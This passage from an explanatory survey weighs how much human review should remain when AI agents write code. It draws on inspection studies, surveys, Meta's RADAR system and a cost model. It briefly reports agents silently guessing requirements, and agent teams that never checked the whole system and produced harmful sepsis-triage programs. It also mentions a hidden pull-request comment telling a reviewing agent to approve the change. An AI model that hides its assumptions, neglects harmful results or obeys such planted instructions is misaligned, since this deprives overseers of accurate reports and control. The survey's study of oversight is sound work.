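Agents may therefore cope without the original theory for some time while making the program harder to understand. None of these studies followed a team long enough to find out whether it eventually lost the ability to change its own system. Treude suggests experiments that could at least show which knowledge matters, in which agents regenerate the same system with different records available and researchers check what behaviour disappears.

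## Surveys and arguments about how much human review should remain

A team can keep understanding its own program by reading each change before merging it. This review takes time that programmers could spend on other work, and people argued about whether it was worthwhile long before agents wrote code.

### What review achieved before agents

The earliest well-documented form of code review was thorough. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), described a procedure IBM had used for about three years. Four people inspected a piece of design or code: a trained moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. Each studied it alone before they met, and at the meeting one of them paraphrased it branch by branch while the others looked for errors. They were not supposed to discuss solutions, and they stopped after two hours because most teams found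 fewer errors after that.

In one IBM case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development, and found them before anyone had run the program. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a business program found 38 errors per thousand lines. The programmers' own tests found another 8, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. These results are impressive, even though they leave out errors that nobody ever found and Fagan was promoting the method.

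A single inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. At Fagan's rates for such code, 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines. One engineer on OpenAI's agent team was responsible for about 2,275 lines a day, which would take 133 person-hours to inspect at the same rates. Inspections of business programs went four to six times faster. Fagan argued that inspections saved money overall, because an error cost 10 to 100 times more to fix late in a project.

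Most companies later adopted much lighter forms of code review. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed 17 people reviewing code at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mostly concerned minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced better solutions.

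*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites two studies of code review. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded in 2015 that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep faults in logic, and that their main value was spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Sadowski and colleagues described similar purposes for review at Google, including shared knowledge of the code.

Counts of review comments probably understate the effect of review. Programmers may write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their code, and maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed their tests. Still, these studies give little support for defending human review mainly as a way to catch deep bugs.

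### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. He first claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. They can look for defects using the whole codebase and its history, enforce style, and write explanations for colleagues. He says human review takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours in large organisations and often delays changes by more than a day.

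His second claim is that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. People can't easily see subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve code that looks right and passes the tests. He also expects verification to become a bottleneck.

The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Monperrus relies heavily on 2022 and 2023 studies of AI reviewers and on agents' scores for fixing reported bugs, which is a different skill from finding unreported ones. Newer results support his case better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a test of twelve current models on correct and faulty versions of chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but they also rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones, depending on the model. A simulation had established which designs were faulty, so the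 test did not cover cases where the right behaviour is in doubt.

The claim about knowledge is weaker because nobody has to read an agent's explanation of a change, even if it is good. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it.

On the second claim, researchers disagree about whether people's attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests and found that, as they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they commented less on the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14 per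 cent, by early 2026. However, for 40 per cent of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the one who had given the agent the task.

Monperrus would keep human approval for some changes:

- high-risk changes, such as those to security-critical parts of regulated systems
- new choices of architecture that will have lasting consequences
- code for which a named person has to bear legal responsibility
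- changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given

The last exception could be very large, because many new features depend on a missing requirement, such as whether the online shop should refund a half-shipped order. The exception is also hard to apply, since agents often guess the requirement without telling anyone.

These exceptions bring Monperrus closer to his opponents than his title suggests. He does not want agents to approve everything, and few people want a programmer to review every spelling correction. The two sides disagree mainly about how many changes should be exceptions and who can be trusted to identify them.

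### When models review models

A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of faults (m = 0.3), two independent reviewers would both miss 9 per cent. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, they would both miss 19.5 per cent. If ρ is 1, they would both miss 30 per cent, because the second reviewer would catch nothing that the first had missed.

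*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers may be close to the bad end of this range. A model reviewing a related model's code shares much of that model's training, and without a separate specification it can only check the code against itself.

Monperrus proposes using several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and requiring them all to agree. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a version of this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Only ten of the pieces were code, and the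 rest were tutorials and presentation scripts.

Different models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may be less effective at checking each other's work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models from five families on fixed claims. Mixing families lowered the error correlation but did not remove the families' shared blind spot.

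Giving reviewers different evidence may help more than using different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models approved 62.9 per cent of risky proposals when they voted on the same evidence and 22.9 per cent when they had independent sources. To check a rewritten program, one agent could read the new code while another ran the old and new programs side by side. For the refund rule, the manager would have to be the independent source.

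Requiring every reviewer to approve a change also blocks more good changes. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good changes, independently of one another, together they will block 49 per cent. A person will probably then have to sort out the false alarms.

A related worry is that models favour their own work. The evidence for this is weaker than it appeared, because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, but two other models judging the same pairs also preferred Claude's code, about 64 per cent of the time. The remaining difference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise found no detectable preference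 for a model's own text, but it did find a general preference for text written by models. If that preference extends to code, a panel of different models wouldn't correct it.

Monperrus also concedes that nobody has a complete defence against hidden instructions. An attacker could use a comment in a pull request to tell the reviewing agent to approve it. The risk matters most for open-source projects, which accept code from strangers.

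### Teams of agents that check less

Adding agents can even make checking worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

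With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one team, therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in another team.

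Part of the reason was that each coder kept to its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, notice harmful results, or try to fix them. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged across the models. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

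Review did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone, or separate agents did it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make review reliable either. In the best arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification and appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams up to the level of single agents and mostly closed the gap on the news task.

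The study used only Anthropic's models, and its standard was what one agent would do, which may not be what a hospital would want. Somebody at the hospital should decide how many missed cases are acceptable for a given saving. But the finding about review is relevant to ordinary teams, because a reviewer who sees one pull request at a time may also never look at the whole system. The finding supports making a named agent or person responsible for the result.

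### What practitioners report

*3100 Opinions* is an analysis of articles and Reddit threads, not a poll. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 of these texts, then used an LLM to label passages in a sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. They used the labels to build, by hand, a theory of how AI affects review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The theory shows which explanations people give, but not how many people accept each one. Vendors wrote some of the texts, and some may be AI-written.

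According to this theory, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply and lose motivation. Polished code makes them less careful, and code whose purpose they don't know takes longer to judge because they have to work out what it was for. Shallow reading then leaves them with less understanding, which makes their next reviews worse. Practitioners disagreed most about whether fully automated review improves quality and security. They also disagreed about whether stricter review policies cause delays. Agarwal and colleagues think that requiring human approval only for important changes speeds work up, while requiring it for every change slows work down.

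*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of numbers. It reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 usable survey responses received in July and August 2026. The table shows how respondents thought review had changed since people began writing code with AI. Respondents not included in the table were neutral.

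| Change in review | Agreed | Disagreed or saw the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviews feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Authors more often can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I want to | 47% | 19% |
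| Review is less useful for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |

Most of these answers support Monperrus's view that the combination of AI authors and human reviewers is under strain. But reviewers were still useful, and many had moved from checking lines to checking whether a change solved the right problem, which agents can't do without the relevant requirements. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so many people probably still learn about the codebase from review.

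Most respondents (78 per cent) thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but AI users found it slightly harder to keep up than non-users, perhaps because overloaded people are quicker to try AI. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

Respondents most often ranked self-review, in which authors check their own changes before asking anyone else to, among the two most helpful remedies. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came second. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

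Only about 9 per cent of the people contacted gave usable answers. They all worked at one company, and they reported what they found helpful rather than what measurably worked. The questions covered problems and remedies, so the results can't be used to estimate how many developers would abolish mandatory review.

### What the rules require

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request. StrongDM's ban on human review would violate both sets of guidelines.

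Laws more often require someone to take responsibility than to read code, and Bodkin and colleagues give several examples. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, but it doesn't specify how much they must understand. Other rules certify the people who run nuclear plants, make medicines or sign financial statements. US banking regulators have detailed guidance on managing the risks of models, but their 2026 revision leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers whether a company has the right processes but not what its staff understand.

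A company could therefore satisfy many of these rules by having a named person approve thousands of changes a week, even if that person had read almost none of the changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly at AI companies. Independent auditors would select pieces of work and require the people responsible to explain the design and the code without help from AI. If nobody on the team could, work on that part would stop until someone could. The proposal is untested, but it would at least distinguish people who understand a change from people who only approved it.

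### Sorting changes by risk

Meta already decides which changes need a human reader on a very large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. A change written by an agent has to pass several stages:

1. The system rejects changes to certain kinds of code, including open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting law.
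2. It checks the record of the standard prompt behind the change. One that has caused an incident in the past 60 days does not qualify.
3. A statistical model estimates the risk of an incident. The change must be among the safest 50 per cent if the prompt has a good record, or otherwise the safest 20 per cent.
4. An LLM reads the code and must classify every part of it as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

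A change that fails any stage goes to a person. RADAR's changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

RADAR handles only the changes that looked safest to begin with, so these figures don't show that it reviews as well as people. Adams and colleagues say the risk model can, for example, catch 60 per cent of incident-causing changes by flagging 10 per cent of all changes. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if nobody reviewed anything. A fair test would randomly assign some qualifying changes to human reviewers. Still, the results suggest that a company can leave many routine changes to machines without an obvious increase in incidents.

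### A worked review budget

Suppose ten engineers at the online shop each have 8 hours a week for review, within the 6 to 10 hours that the median respondent reported to Newman and colleagues. The team then has 80 hours a week. Its agents produce 200 changes a week of 500 lines each, roughly the output per engineer of OpenAI's team. At 500 lines an hour, close to the pace of Fagan's inspections of business code, one change takes an hour to read. The team can therefore read 80 of the 200 changes, or 40 per cent.

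The value of reading a change is

value per hour = q × c × d / t

where q is the chance that it still contains a serious fault after the automatic checks, c is the cost of that fault, d is the chance that the reader catches it, and t is the reading time in hours. Strong automatic checks lower q. Greater possible harm raises c, and so does a fault that is hard to undo, such as deleted records.

The numbers of changes, fault rates, costs and shares to read in the table are all assumptions, as is the value of d, which is 60 per cent throughout.

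| Type of change | Changes | q | c | Value per hour | Share read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, customer records, deletions | 40 | 5% | $10,000 | $300 | All | 40 |
| New features and shop rules | 60 | 10% | $1,000 | $60 | 1 in 3 | 20 |
| Rewrites checked against old code | 60 | 2% | $1,000 | $12 | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| Wording, layout, unused code | 40 | 1% | $100 | $0.60 | 1 in 20 | 2 |

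The team reads all 40 payment and data changes and a sample of 28 others. That leaves 12 hours for changes that AI reviewers flag as doubtful. Machines alone check the remaining 120 changes.

Without any human review, faults would cost an expected $27,240 a week. The 68 planned hours of review prevent about $13,300 of this. Reviewing 80 changes picked at random would prevent only about $6,500. Reviewing all 200 would prevent about $16,300, so the plan prevents around four fifths as much in a third of the time.

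If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, only the payment and data changes are worth reading just to find faults, which is close to Monperrus's position. There is also a case for reading some new features, because the formula leaves out that engineers learn how the program works and may notice that a rule isn't what the manager wanted.

The samples of low-risk changes prevent almost nothing, but they help the team find out whether its assumptions are right. Reading six rewrites a week gives 78 in a quarter. If the readers find no serious faults, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below

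3 / (78 × 0.6) = 6.4%

Confirming the assumed 2 per cent in this way would require reading 250 rewrites without finding a fault, which would take about 42 weeks.

Mistakes in sorting changes by risk can matter more than the sampling rate. Suppose five of the 100 rewrites and wording changes actually affect payments, as a new sentence on the help page would if it promised a refund the shop doesn't give. Those five would add about $2,500 to the expected weekly cost of faults, twice the $1,240 assumed for all 100. A team should be wary of letting the agent that wrote a change also decide how risky it is.

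Sorting also doesn't remove the limit on human attention. If the agents' output doubled and the mix stayed the same, the 80 payment and data changes would take all of the team's review time. If output tripled, the team couldn't read even all of the payment and data changes. The team could reduce the reading by putting the refund rules in one small module that few changes need to touch, or by proving that refunds never exceed payments and having people read the specification instead of the code.
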